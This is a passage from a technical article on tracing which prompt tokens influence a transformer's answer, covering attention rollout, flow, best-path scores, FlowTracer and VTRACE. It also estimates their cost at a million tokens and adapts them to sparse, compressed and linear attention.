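Rollout's one relative success in these experiments came when Jin and colleagues compared the scores with gradients instead of replacements. It then equalled or beat RIFT for the two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in the mixed layout. Replacement is closer to what most users mean when they ask whether a token mattered, but the result clearly depends on which measure is used.

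RIFT's success is puzzling because, if attention weights stayed fixed and were all that mattered, influence would be the sum over all paths, which is what rollout computes. Jin and colleagues suggest that content travels along a few strong paths, through attention heads that specialise in copying and retrieval. Another reason may be that the vectors arriving along thousands of weak paths partly cancel out, which rollout can't account for.

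All this evidence comes from models of at most 4 billion parameters that give one-token answers, mostly to lookup questions. On long inputs, the first token can also rank too high. Its link to itself always has a resistance of 1, while other tokens' self-links have resistances of up to 2, and a path adds this resistance for each layer in which it stays at the same token. In a 28-layer model where the answer position gives token 1, an attention sink, a weight of 0.6, token 1 has a total resistance of about 30. An ordinary token that gives itself little attention has a resistance of about 54 from its self-links in the other 27 layers alone, so it ranks below the sink even if the answer position gives it full attention in one layer. Removing token 1 from the ranking fixes this without changing the other scores.

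The second problem is harder to fix. The number of paths doesn't affect RIFT when all links are equal, but when weights vary, the best of a million paths tends to be better than the best of ten. On long inputs, this could give early tokens an advantage that wouldn't show up in tests on 300 tokens.

### Paths through generated tokens

In rollout, flow and RIFT, a path runs up through the layers and ends at one answer position. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and in those cases the attention graph stops too early. Suppose a model reads an invoice, writes "the total is 480", and later answers "96". Rollout from the answer may lead back to "480" in the model's own text. That token counts as an input, so the trace ends before it reaches the invoice.

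Two methods from 2026 replace the layered graph with one that has a single node per token. A path can go from a prompt token to a generated token, on to later generated tokens, and finally to the answer. But combining the layers loses their order. Within the prompt, information can hop at most L times, and each hop has to happen in a higher layer than the last. The combined graph also contains chains that break these rules, so some of its paths can't exist in the network.

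FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, developed for training models, builds its links from attention averaged over heads and the middle third of the layers. It first computes how strongly each token i connects to the answer:

h(i) = Σ W(i, k) · h(k), summed over all later tokens k

with h = 1 at the end point behind the answer tokens. W(i, k) is the averaged weight with which token k reads token i. Unrolled, this is a sum over all paths to the answer, as in rollout. FlowTracer then multiplies each link by h(k)/h(i), which removes dead ends and makes the links leaving each token sum to one. Finally, it sends an equal amount from every question token and records how much passes through each token on the way. Despite its name, the method doesn't solve a maximum-flow problem.

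Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and had Qwen3-4B-Base regenerate the rest. Blocking the tokens with the most flow changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow. FlowTracer therefore finds tokens that the model depends on. Many of them are punctuation marks and line breaks, which might collect information from the preceding clause. They might also be attention sinks, which can disrupt a model when blocked even if they carry no evidence.

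When Dong and colleagues gave the 40% of tokens with the most flow 50% more weight in training, Qwen3-4B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1 to 39.4 with a context of 1,000 tokens, and from 44.8 to 48.6 with 8,000. They expect noisier attention graphs at 16,000 tokens and beyond. FlowTracer's scores are also a poor guide to which passage of a prompt mattered. Every question token sends out the same amount, and later ones also pass on what they receive from earlier ones, so the first question token's position alone gives it the lowest score a question token can have.

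VTRACE, presented by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, scores the prompt tokens themselves. It works on models that answer questions about images, where small patches of the image serve as tokens. Its links use value vectors. For each link, VTRACE subtracts the average value vector of all image or all text tokens, depending on which kind the source is, and measures how far the remainder points in the direction of the reading token's update. After dividing all the links by the largest one, it adds up paths of every length:

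R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The damping factor γ reduces the weight of paths with more hops. The sum is finite because every hop leads to a later token. A token's score is the total weight in R of its paths to the chosen output, multiplied by one plus the total weight of paths reaching it from earlier tokens. The last step rescales image scores relative to text scores, based on how much the probability drops when the whole image or all the text is missing.

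In one example, the evidence for an answer is a police officer's cap, which influences the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranks 164th by its direct link to the answer, 51st by its best path and 2nd by the sum over all paths. Summing therefore identifies evidence that the best path misses, which is the opposite of the RIFT result.

Indirect paths also mattered in broader tests, which are stronger evidence than one example. Yuan and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's original response as they removed prompt tokens in order of their scores, and again as they restored them. The following results are averages across six benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B, with image and text tokens ranked together.

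| Method | Removing tokens (lower is better) | Restoring tokens (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| FlowTracer | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| VTRACE | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Removing the indirect paths worsened VTRACE's results to 0.27 and 0.47, a much larger loss than removing any other component caused. Yuan and colleagues didn't include RIFT or a best-path version of VTRACE, so the experiment doesn't compare the two rules on the same links.

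The different tasks can explain much of the apparent contradiction. Jin and colleagues asked the model for one token that it could copy in a single jump, so the best path contained nearly everything. Yuan and colleagues traced whole responses with written reasoning, where one piece of evidence can support many intermediate words. VTRACE also reduces the weak links that distort rollout, first by removing what all tokens of the same kind share and then by reducing the weight of long chains.

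Damping doesn't remove the position artifact from a sum over all paths. Suppose that every token reads all earlier tokens equally and that the links into each token, after damping, add up to a number g below 1. A token at position i then has a total in R towards position t of approximately

(g/t) · (t/i)^g

With g = ½, a token at position 1,000 gets about 22 times the total of one at position 500,000, although the model processes both in the same way. Yuan and colleagues report measurements at around 3,000 tokens and leave long multimodal contexts to future work, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

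For a short answer that a model could have copied from one place in a long prompt, RIFT without the first token is the better-supported choice. When the model reasons at length before answering, a damped sum through the generated tokens can reach the evidence, where RIFT would stop at the last intermediate step. Computing the same sum with uniform attention is a useful check, because a ranking that differs from the uniform one can't come from path counts alone.

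## Computing the scores at a million tokens

Rollout, flow and the best-path score all start from the attention matrices of every layer. For a few hundred tokens, these matrices fit easily in memory. In a dense decoder with a causal mask, every token can attend to all earlier tokens, so one attention matrix for n = 10⁶ tokens has about n²/2 = 5 × 10¹¹ entries, which take up 1 TB at two bytes each. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 of these matrices, so a single run produces about 1,000 TB of attention weights. Averaging the heads within each layer still leaves 32 TB.

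Memory becomes a problem well before a million tokens. In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate that the attention matrix for each head in each layer takes 20 GB at 100,000 tokens, including the empty half above the diagonal. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 8 heads each, so its matrices would take 5.4 TB in total, although the paper gives 3.84 TB.

Multiplying the matrices would be slow even if they fit in memory. An ordinary product of two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, or 2 × 10¹⁸ for a million tokens. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for one data-centre GPU, the 31 products for 32 layers would take 43 hours. Skipping the zeros above the diagonal would cut this to about 7 hours. These running times, like the others for a million tokens, were calculated, not measured. The result would include a row of scores for each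 of the million positions, although most questions concern only one position.

Attention flow is infeasible to compute at a million tokens. Abnar and Zuidema give its time complexity as d²n⁴, where d is the number of layers. For 32 layers, that is about 10²⁷ operations, or about 80,000 years on the same GPU. Real solvers may be faster than this bound, but Jin and colleagues needed about 73 seconds to compute flow for each prompt of at most 307 tokens, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for rollout.

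In some models, such as the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, flow equals the limit set by the top layer. For these models, a running total of the answer position's top-layer weights, taken backwards from the end of the prompt, gives every token's flow in about a million additions. But these scores mainly reproduce the order of the tokens, so they are of little use.

### One row instead of a million

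Abnar and Zuidema give the complexity of rollout as d · n², but their recursion starts at the bottom layer and multiplies whole matrices, which takes far more, on the order of n³ operations per layer. The d · n² figure fits the calculation of a single output row.

To get that row, let r be a row vector of length n with a 1 at the answer position and 0 everywhere else. The product r · R is the answer position's row of R. Since R = Â_L · … · Â₁, one can multiply r by Â_L first, multiply the result by Â_(L−1), and continue down to Â₁, so that no step multiplies two matrices. In layer ℓ, the entry for token j changes as follows:

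r(j) ← (1 − λ_ℓ) · r(j) + λ_ℓ · Σ r(i) · A_ℓ(i, j), summed over all tokens i from j onwards

This is the random walk from the answer, and r(j) is the probability that the walk is at token j. In the three-token decoder, r starts as (0, 0, 1), becomes (0.3, 0.05, 0.65) after the top layer, and becomes (0.5075, 0.07, 0.4225) after the bottom layer. These final values are the rollout scores found earlier by listing all the paths.

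Each step uses every attention weight only once, so a program can compute a small piece of the matrix, use it and discard it. Modern attention kernels (programs that run on a GPU as one unit) already work this way. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) splits the matrix into tiles that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and never writes the full matrix to the slower main memory. Nvidia's A100 has 192 KB of on-chip memory per processor and 40 to 80 GB of main memory.

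Training needs the attention weights a second time, to compute gradients. Dao and colleagues recompute them from the queries, the keys and a stored normaliser for each token. Let zᵢ be the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by for reading token i. Then

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √128 − zᵢ)

gives any single weight without the rest of its row. *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) describes the same exchange of extra computation for memory. Jin and colleagues list it as a limitation that fused kernels don't return attention weights. Recomputing the weights gets round this limitation, as in the following procedure.

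```
r ← n zeros, then r[answer position] ← 1
for layer ℓ = L, L−1, …, 1:
    u ← n zeros
    load the saved token vectors of layer ℓ
    for each head:
        compute its queries Q and keys K; load its normalisers z
        for each block I of reading tokens where r is not all zero:
            for each block J that I can attend to:
                P ← exp(Q[I] · K[J]ᵀ / √128 − z[I])
                set P to 0 wherever j comes after i
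                u[J] ← u[J] + r[I] · P / (number of heads)
    r ← (1 − λ_ℓ) · r + λ_ℓ · u
return r
```

In the top layer, only the answer position has a non-zero r, so the program computes only that position's row of attention. It needs all the rows in the other 31 layers.

An existing attention kernel can do this computation. In training, the backward pass of an attention head computes the gradient for token j's value vector by summing, over all reading tokens i, a(i, j) times the gradient arriving at i. If a program supplies r in place of the arriving gradient, the kernel returns the sum the procedure needs. The gradient at each token has 128 coordinates, so one call can process 128 different vectors r and trace 128 answer tokens at once, which is useful when the answer is a paragraph rather than a single word.

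*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a related idea to score a model's internal components. It sends one target vector backwards from the output and scores each component with a dot product, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components. These scores measure something different from rollout scores, but both methods save computation because one output needs only one vector.

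### Time and memory for one answer

For each pair of tokens, a head multiplies 128 pairs of numbers and adds the products, which takes about 256 operations. For 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1,024 heads, the total is 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or five to six minutes at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. This agrees with *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025), which gives 2n² times the head width for comparing all queries with all keys and about half of that under a causal mask. Computing the exponentials adds some time because GPUs are slower at them than at matrix products.

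The original run also compares queries and keys, then combines the value vectors, which takes equally long, so its attention takes about 11 minutes. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that attention can account for over 90% of a run's time at a million tokens, so tracing one answer adds roughly half the time of a dense run. The report's two open models, which accept a million tokens, have 28 layers of 28 heads and 48 layers of 40 heads. With the same head width, computing their scores would take an estimated 4 and 10 minutes. The heads within a layer are independent, so several GPUs can share them.

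Using an existing training kernel takes longer. According to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), the backward pass performs five matrix products and the forward pass performs two. Rollout needs only one of the five, plus a product with r that takes much less compute, but the existing kernel computes all five and takes about 27 minutes. A dedicated kernel that traces 128 answer tokens together performs two matrix products and takes about 11 minutes.

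Memory is the harder requirement to meet. Each token vector has 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes each, a million tokens take about 8 GB per layer and 262 GB for all 32 layers. The normalisers add only 0.13 GB per layer. A run on a long prompt normally discards the token vectors of lower layers as it moves to higher ones. Yang and colleagues process prompts in chunks of 32,768 tokens, because the temporary values of a single feed-forward block in their 7B model would otherwise take 71 GB at a million tokens. A program for tracing answers has to save each chunk's token vectors before the run discards them.

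These vectors can be kept in CPU memory because rollout needs each layer's vectors only once per answer. Loading 8 GB at 25 GB per second takes a third of a second, which is short compared with the ten seconds of computation per layer. When generating text, moving stored keys and values back and forth is too slow because every new token needs all of them, as *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) explains.

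The recomputed weights must match the original ones, but long-context models often change the attention formula for long inputs. Yang and colleagues trained their model on up to 262,144 tokens and extend it to a million at run time by mapping the distances between tokens to smaller numbers. They also multiply the scores by a factor that grows with length and is about 1.3 at a million tokens. A tracing program that leaves out either change computes the wrong weights. An easy test is whether the entries of r add up to one after every layer. If they don't, the normalisers don't match the recomputed scores.

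The average score at a million tokens is 0.000001, which is too small for float16 to represent accurately, so r should stay in 32 bits.

### Which variants fit the same procedure

For links weighted by value-vector length, the program multiplies token j's contribution by ‖f(xⱼ)‖ before adding it to u. To rescale each row to sum to one, it also needs the row's total before it starts. The original run can provide this total if each value vector's length is appended to it as an extra coordinate, because attention then averages that coordinate along with the others. Otherwise, the program needs a first pass to compute the totals, which doubles the time to about 11 minutes.

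Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted method builds its matrix from the bottom layer up, but the last row can also be computed from the top down. Gradients travel in the same direction, so both calculations can share one backward pass. Within each tile, the program multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative results to zero and applies r. The training kernel's five matrix products already include the one that produces these gradients, so the estimated time is about 27 minutes per explained output. Explaining 128 words takes 128 backward passes, whereas plain rollout can trace 128 positions in one pass.

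The best-path search replaces the sum over reading tokens with a minimum, which changes the order of the loops. A sum over heads can wait until the end, but the minimum has to be taken over head-averaged weights. The program therefore has to go through all 32 heads for each tile and average the results before taking the minimum. The number of matrix products stays the same. Saving the chosen link for every token and layer, so that the paths can be recovered, takes only 128 MB.

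Lengths that allow for cancellation between heads are harder to compute, because the program has to add up 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each pair of tokens. The squared length of a sum depends only on the dot products between its parts, so computing the 32 × 32 dot products of each token's head vectors once reduces the work per pair from about 260,000 operations to about 2,000. GlobEnc, which *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses to find the important tokens in a prompt, uses lengths of this type.

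ALTI has no such shortcut, because it adds up absolute values coordinate by coordinate. Forming the whole vector takes 32 × 4,096 multiplications per pair of tokens, whereas comparing queries with keys takes 32 × 128.

| Score for one answer, 32 layers, 10⁶ tokens | Estimated time on one GPU |
|---|---|
| Rollout, plain attention | 5 to 6 minutes |
| Rollout, value-vector lengths | 5 to 11 minutes |
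| Best path | 5 to 6 minutes |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | about 27 minutes |
| ALTI with rollout | about 6 hours |

The figure for ALTI counts two passes, because its rows need rescaling as well, and leaves out the time for the absolute values.

### Keeping only the strongest links

Most attention weights on a long prompt are tiny, which makes it tempting to keep only the k largest in each row. For rollout this is riskier than it looks, because the losses multiply from layer to layer. If truncation keeps a share p of every row's attention, each layer passes on 1 − λ(1 − p) of the mass, and after L layers the total is

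(1 − λ(1 − p))^L

| Share of each row kept | Mass left after 32 layers, λ = ½ | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4% | 44% |
| 95% | 44% | 85% |
| 99% | 85% | 97% |

In an 80-layer model at the conventional λ, keeping three quarters of the attention in each layer loses almost all of the total rollout weight. Keeping 99% leaves only 67% of it.

Many programs rescale the shortened rows so that they sum to one again. The final scores then also sum to one, so the output shows no sign of the loss. Suppose an attention sink receives 60% of each row, a few other tokens receive 15%, and the remaining 25% is spread over the rest of the prompt. Dropping that 25% and rescaling raises the sink's share from 60% to 80%. With λ = 0.1 and 32 layers, this reduces the share that escapes the sink from 14% to 7%, ignoring mass that arrives by other routes. The dropped entries were also the ones most likely to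 reach the middle of the document.

Without rescaling, each score is a lower limit, and the true value can exceed it by no more than the total loss. At a million tokens, a loss of 3% is 30,000 times the average score. This may not matter for a passage that holds a tenth of the mass, but it makes the ranking of weak tokens meaningless.

A rollout score above zero doesn't prove that the model kept a direct link between two tokens. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examines a video model whose attention keeps only the top k links. Rollout still gave scores to pairs of positions whose direct link the model had cut, because it also counts paths through other positions. These pairs held about 48% of the mass outside the diagonal.

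Truncation doesn't save much. To find the largest weights in a row, a program first has to compare the query with every key, which is the step that takes the most computation. Partly for this reason, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, call such fine-grained selection impractical during prompt processing for the methods they tested. The result also needs a lot of storage. At 1,000 links per token and head, with two bytes for each weight and four for its position, it takes up 6 TB, more than twenty times as much as the saved token vectors.

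A safer way to save time is to skip reading tokens that hold almost none of r. If the program skips tokens that together hold 0.1% of the mass in each of the 31 layers and leaves that mass where it is, at most 1.6% ends up in the wrong place at λ = ½. This limit can be calculated in advance because the errors add up instead of multiplying. The saving depends on how concentrated r is, so it should be greatest in the upper layers, before the walk has spread.

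### How concentrated attention is on long inputs

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* counted how many tokens a head in Llama 3 8B needs to collect 75% of the last token's attention, using 50 texts of 4,000 tokens made from Wikipedia excerpts. A small part of the 4,000 was enough, especially in deeper layers, while the first layer spread its attention more widely. This supports truncation less than it seems to, because rollout loses nearly all its mass when truncation keeps only 75% of the attention.

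The same work also reports entropy, which is 0 when all attention goes to one token and grows as attention spreads. While the model generated its answers, entropy averaged 1.93 for finding one fact hidden in a long text (a "needle in a haystack") and 2.27 for answering questions, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 7 to 10 tokens. Attention can still have a long tail at these averages. On a 100,000-token prompt, a head could put 87% of its attention on one token and spread the other 13% evenly over the whole text without exceeding 1.93. Dropping a tail of that size in every row would leave rollout with about 12% of its mass at λ = ½.

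Most of the remaining evidence concerns accuracy. When the model attended to only its top k = 10 tokens while generating, it solved the needle test at a million tokens every time. On prompts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, to keep 95% of the full model's performance it needed 0.001% of the tokens for the needle test, 0.23% for questions and 8.87% for counting words. The same paper's claim that 1% of the tokens is always enough on the benchmark as a whole depends on picking a favourable k. At 131,072 tokens, the model scored 74 with k = 128, 64 with k = 512 and 59 with k = 8,192, against 75 with full attention.

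These results show that a model can often answer without the tail of its attention, but not that the tail is small. In these experiments, the model processed the prompt with full attention, then dropped the tail only from the attention rows of newly generated tokens and rescaled the remaining weights. Rollout, however, uses the rows of all the tokens in the prompt.

Nawrot and colleagues tested six selection methods on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. They found that they could drop a larger share of the links on longer inputs. This suggests that keeping a smaller share may be enough as inputs grow, but the finding is again about accuracy.

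Yang and colleagues have the most useful tool here, because it measures the kept share p at a million tokens without storing a matrix. The normaliser z is the logarithm of a sum over all the tokens that a row can read. Computing it a second time over the kept tokens alone gives

p = exp(z_kept − z_full)

for each reading token and head. They used this formula on million-token texts to find heads whose selection kept too little, and then kept more links for those heads. Their experience is also a warning about tuning on short inputs. The original selection settings came from sequences of under 32,000 tokens, because the search needed full attention matrices. With these settings, needle retrieval in the 7B model fell to 60% or lower at some lengths beyond 400,000 tokens. Correcting the settings, together with a change to the positions used for selecting tokens, recovered most of the loss.

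### Grouping tokens into blocks

Readers usually want to know which paragraph mattered, and scores for blocks of tokens are enough for that. Summing finished token scores within each block is always exact, but grouping tokens before the calculation makes the matrices much smaller. With blocks of 128 tokens, a million tokens become 7,813 blocks, and one head-averaged matrix shrinks from 1 TB to about 61 MB. Ordinary matrix products are then easy, so a single set of block matrices can be reused for any position. Building these matrices accurately still requires comparing all queries and keys, which takes five minutes.

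The usual block matrix contains the average attention that the tokens of block I give to block J as a whole. A rollout with this matrix gives exact block scores if, in every layer below the top one and for every pair of blocks, at least one of two conditions holds:

- all tokens in block I give the same total attention to block J
- r is spread evenly over the tokens in block I when the calculation reaches that layer

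The top layer causes no error if the answer position has a block to itself. To see why the conditions matter, suppose a block has two tokens, one that gives 0.9 of its attention to a clause in a contract and another that gives it 0.1. The block average is 0.5, which is correct if r is the same for both tokens. But if all of the block's r is on the first token, the clause should receive 0.9 of the mass that attention moves, and the grouped calculation gives it little more than half of that.

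Real prompts violate both conditions where it matters most. In a record such as "river: M", the answer depends on only one token. Blocks should therefore be small around likely evidence and can be larger in uniform filler text. Each attention sink should have its own block, since it can otherwise make a whole block look important. To estimate the error, one can compute the exact rows for a few answers and compare their block totals with the grouped results.

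Shortcuts that compare an average query with an average key introduce a further error. Softmax is not linear, so the attention computed from an average query differs from the average attention of the individual queries. Averaging over a block of 128 tokens can hide a single strong match before softmax is applied.

### Tools that trace long inputs

Rosser and colleagues built the tool that comes closest to tracing at this scale. Stream finds a small set of attention links for every head without computing the full matrix. It works on blocks of, for example, 32 tokens:

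1. For each block of reading tokens, divide the earlier text into k ranges.
2. Cut every range in half and score each half by its best match with the reading tokens, testing one block from that half.
3. Keep the k best halves, and repeat until each one is a single block.

Stream's running time grows as T log T for T tokens, and its memory use grows in proportion to T. Stream looks for the smallest k at which the model, restricted to the selected links, generates the same two tokens as before.

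Rosser and colleagues describe the method as suitable for 100,000 tokens on consumer GPUs and as a framework for millions. Their case studies only go up to 20,000 tokens. They use two small models, a distilled DeepSeek R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 1B.

| Experiment | Input length | Links removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning on mathematics problems | 3,000 to 10,000 tokens | 97% to 99% |
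| Needle in a haystack | 1,000 to 20,000 tokens | 90% to 96% |
| Graph of paths from the needle to the output | 1,000 tokens | not given |

For reasoning texts of these lengths, the selected links took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full matrices. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation is still slower than they would like.

The error is much less certain than the amount of computation. Two matching output tokens show that the remaining links are enough to start an answer, but not that they hold most of the attention. The search can also miss a strong match because it tests one block from each half, then discards the losing half without testing its other blocks. A fixed k removes a larger share of the links for tokens late in the prompt, which have more blocks to choose from. In some tests, needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens were missed.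 Losing links there is a problem for rollout because the walk starts at the end.

The path graph comes from a single comparison on 1,000 tokens. The model found the needle when Rosser and colleagues kept 6 blocks per row, but failed when they kept 3. They subtracted the second set of links from the first, which left the links present only in the successful run. The remaining paths reached the output through two groups of blocks. This method is closer to an intervention than rollout is, but it leaves out the residual connection and the feed-forward blocks, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for it.

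Researchers have rarely run other methods on inputs this long. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proposes a score that uses second derivatives. Computing it takes 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. If the time grows with the square of the length, one input of a million tokens would take over three days. Splitting the text into overlapping windows nearly halved the time but lowered the method's faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54. Windows could reduce faithfulness more on longer texts, because the evidence and the answer may be far apart.

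One can also change the model instead of the tracing method. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training of Llama 3.2 1B that left about 0.4% of its attention links active in a context of 8,192 tokens. The sparse model found a hidden fact 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary version given the same amount of further training. Rollout on the sparse model can omit the inactive links without losing accuracy, because the model doesn't use them. But the scores describe the retrained model rather than the original, and the paper calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

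For an unmodified dense model, the exact one-row calculation looks like the better choice if a few minutes of GPU time per answer are acceptable. Stream's selection could speed it up for repeated use. The normalisers from the original run would then provide the missing error measurement, because they show how much of each row the selected links contain.

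## Models with sparse, compressed or linear attention

The procedure for tracing one answer assumes dense attention, in which every layer lets a token attend to itself and all earlier tokens. This assumption fits the Qwen2.5-1M models of 2025, which, as Nawrot and colleagues note, add sparse selection only after training, but not the open million-token models that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released in 2026.

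*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models, Flash and Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a successor. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts the layers of each type in V4-Flash. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Layers | What a token attends to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 2 layers: only the last 128 tokens; 21 layers: 512 selected summaries, one per 4 tokens; 20 layers: all summaries, one per 128 tokens |
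| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | the same two kinds of summary in alternating layers, with 1,024 selected |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | 2 layers: only the last 128 tokens; 18 layers: 512 selected summaries, one per 2 tokens; 20 layers: 512 selected tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 69 layers: a fixed-size state (linear attention); 24 layers: all earlier tokens |

The DeepSeek layers that use summaries or selected tokens also attend to the last 128 tokens individually. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that for K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot AI kept the 69 linear layers and replaced the 24 dense ones with DeepSeek's token selection.

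### Sliding windows

Sliding windows remove links from the attention graph, so L layers with a window of w tokens reach only about w·L positions back. The 40 stacked windows of V4.1-Flash reach 5,080 tokens back, so information from earlier in a million-token prompt has to pass through at least one long-range link. Google's Gemma 3 also combines windowed and long-range attention, with windows of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers.

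Information seems to travel a much shorter distance through windows than the graph allows. DeepSeek sometimes has to rebuild the window layers' stored keys and values. An exact rebuild of 20 layers, half the model, would need the last 2,560 tokens (20 × 128), but DeepSeek processes only the last 128 and cuts every window link that reaches further back. It reports a negligible effect on response quality.

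In rollout with the conventional λ = ½, however, the random walk would end about 1,270 tokens back on average, and almost never within the last 128, if each of the 40 layers spread its attention evenly over its window. With λ = 0.1, the average would be about 250. DeepSeek's result gives little reason to trust a high rollout score that comes from a long chain of window hops, though it doesn't refute these scores outright. The model could still reach distant tokens through long-range links, and the test measured responses rather than the influence of tokens.

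### Selected tokens

DeepSeek's sparse attention uses a small scoring network, the indexer, to choose what each token attends to. For reading token t and an earlier entry s, the indexer computes

I(t, s) = Σₕ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · k_s)

with its own small queries and keys, summed over its heads, and weights wₕ that depend on token t. The layer keeps the k entries with the highest scores and computes ordinary attention weights over those alone.

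All attention heads share the selection, so a selecting layer of V4-Flash has at most 640 links per token (512 summaries and 128 recent tokens). At six bytes per link, the head-averaged matrix for a million tokens takes 3.8 GB, compared with 1 TB for a dense layer. The smaller matrix is exact because the links it omits have zero attention weight.

But the graph omits the selection step. Suppose the decisive clause of a contract has the 513th-highest index score and just misses the selection, while a boilerplate paragraph ranked just above it is selected but receives a tiny attention weight. In this layer, rollout assigns no weight to the clause and almost none to the boilerplate. Yet deleting the boilerplate would bring the clause into the selection and could change the answer. Nawrot and colleagues point out that the indexer still scores every pair of tokens, though with less computation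 than full attention. Any earlier token can therefore affect the selection.

Gradient weighting doesn't recover this effect, because no gradient passes through the top-k selection. One can isolate the effect by removing a token in two separate runs, one that keeps the original selection and one that reruns the indexer. The difference between the two results is the token's influence through the selection.

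V4.1-Flash has 38 layers with long-range attention but runs the indexer only 8 times per token, and the other 30 layers reuse an earlier selection. In the upper half, the first indexer picks a pool of at most 16,384 candidates, and the four later indexers can choose only from that pool. If the first indexer leaves a passage out of the pool, no later layer can attend to it directly.

### Keys from lower layers

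V4.1-Flash shares keys and values between layers, which changes where links start. In an ordinary transformer, a link in layer 35 starts from the vector that token j has after layer 34. In V4.1-Flash, the long-range links of layers 21 to 40 all start from token j's vector after layer 20. The 18 long-range layers below these form three groups of six, and the links in each group start from the vectors that enter its first layer.

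A path can therefore contain at most four long-range hops, one in the upper half and one in each lower group. A program that wrongly placed these links between neighbouring layers would allow 38 and overstate collapse. With λ = ½ and attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens, 38 layers give 19 hops on average, more than the 15.4 needed to reach token 1 from position 1,000,000. With four hops, ignoring the short window hops, the walk reaches token 1 about 0.05% of the time.

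The one-row calculation needs only a small change. In each upper layer, the program puts the mass on long-range links into a second vector instead of r. At layer 20, it adds that vector to r. It does the same within each lower group.

### Summaries of many tokens

In compressed attention, a link leads to a summary instead of a token, so rollout needs a second step that divides the link among the tokens behind it:

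link from token j to token i = Σ a(i, s) · c(s, j), summed over all summaries s

Here a(i, s) is token i's attention weight on summary s, and c(s, j) is token j's share of that summary. If token i's weight on a summary of 128 tokens is 0.3, and token j supplies 60% of the summary, the link between i and j is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Dividing the 0.3 equally among the 128 tokens would make the link 0.0023.

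DeepSeek-V4 computes these shares with a softmax, separately for each of the summary's 512 coordinates, so a token can supply most of one coordinate and almost none of another. Averaging the shares over the coordinates gives one number per token, and these numbers still sum to one. But the average can hide a token that dominates the few coordinates the model later uses. Measuring the length of each token's contribution is safer, for the same reason as with ordinary value vectors. In the layers that produce one summary for every four tokens, each summary draws on eight tokens, so most tokens contribute to two neighbouring summaries and need a link to each.

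The shares depend on the tokens' content, so replacing one token changes its neighbours' shares as well as its own. A graph with fixed shares does not represent this effect.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler design in *Recursive Sparse Attention*. They trained Qwen3-4B to use a tree of summaries and tested it on up to 2 million tokens. Each summary's value vector is the plain average of those of its 16 children, which may themselves be summaries. A link to a summary of 256 tokens therefore divides into 256 equal parts. This division is exact for the value vectors, but rollout can't distinguish those 256 tokens in that layer. If every token in a long passage has the same score, the model may have attended only to the passage's summary.

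### Linear attention as a matrix

A linear attention layer has no attention weights to start from. It stores what it has read in a state S of fixed size, which each new token updates. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, use a simple version:

S_t = D_t · S_(t−1) + k_t · v_tᵀ and o_t = S_tᵀ · q_t

D_t is a diagonal matrix of decay factors between 0 and 1, and k, v and q are the token's key, value and query. (Their layer also multiplies the output by a gate.) Substituting the first equation into itself until the state is empty gives

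o_t = Σ α(t, s) · v_s, with α(t, s) = q_tᵀ · D_t · D_(t−1) · … · D_(s+1) · k_s

The numbers α(t, s) form an implicit attention matrix. They take the place of attention weights in the formula, although the layer never computes them individually. In 2024, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf derived such matrices, one per channel, for Mamba, a state-space model that also carries a fixed-size state from token to token.

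Kimi Delta Attention, the linear attention in K3, adds a correction. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes it for a model with the same 3:1 mix of linear and dense layers. Each token retrieves the value stored under its key and writes only the difference between that value and its own. With keys of length 1 and a full-strength write, this multiplies the earlier state by I − k_t·k_tᵀ before adding the new value.

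That correction easily produces negative entries in the implicit matrix. Suppose token 1 has the key (1, 0), token 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8), and nothing decays. After token 2's correction, token 1's value is stored under (0.64, −0.48). If token 2's query is (0, 1), its row of the matrix is (−0.48, 0.8).

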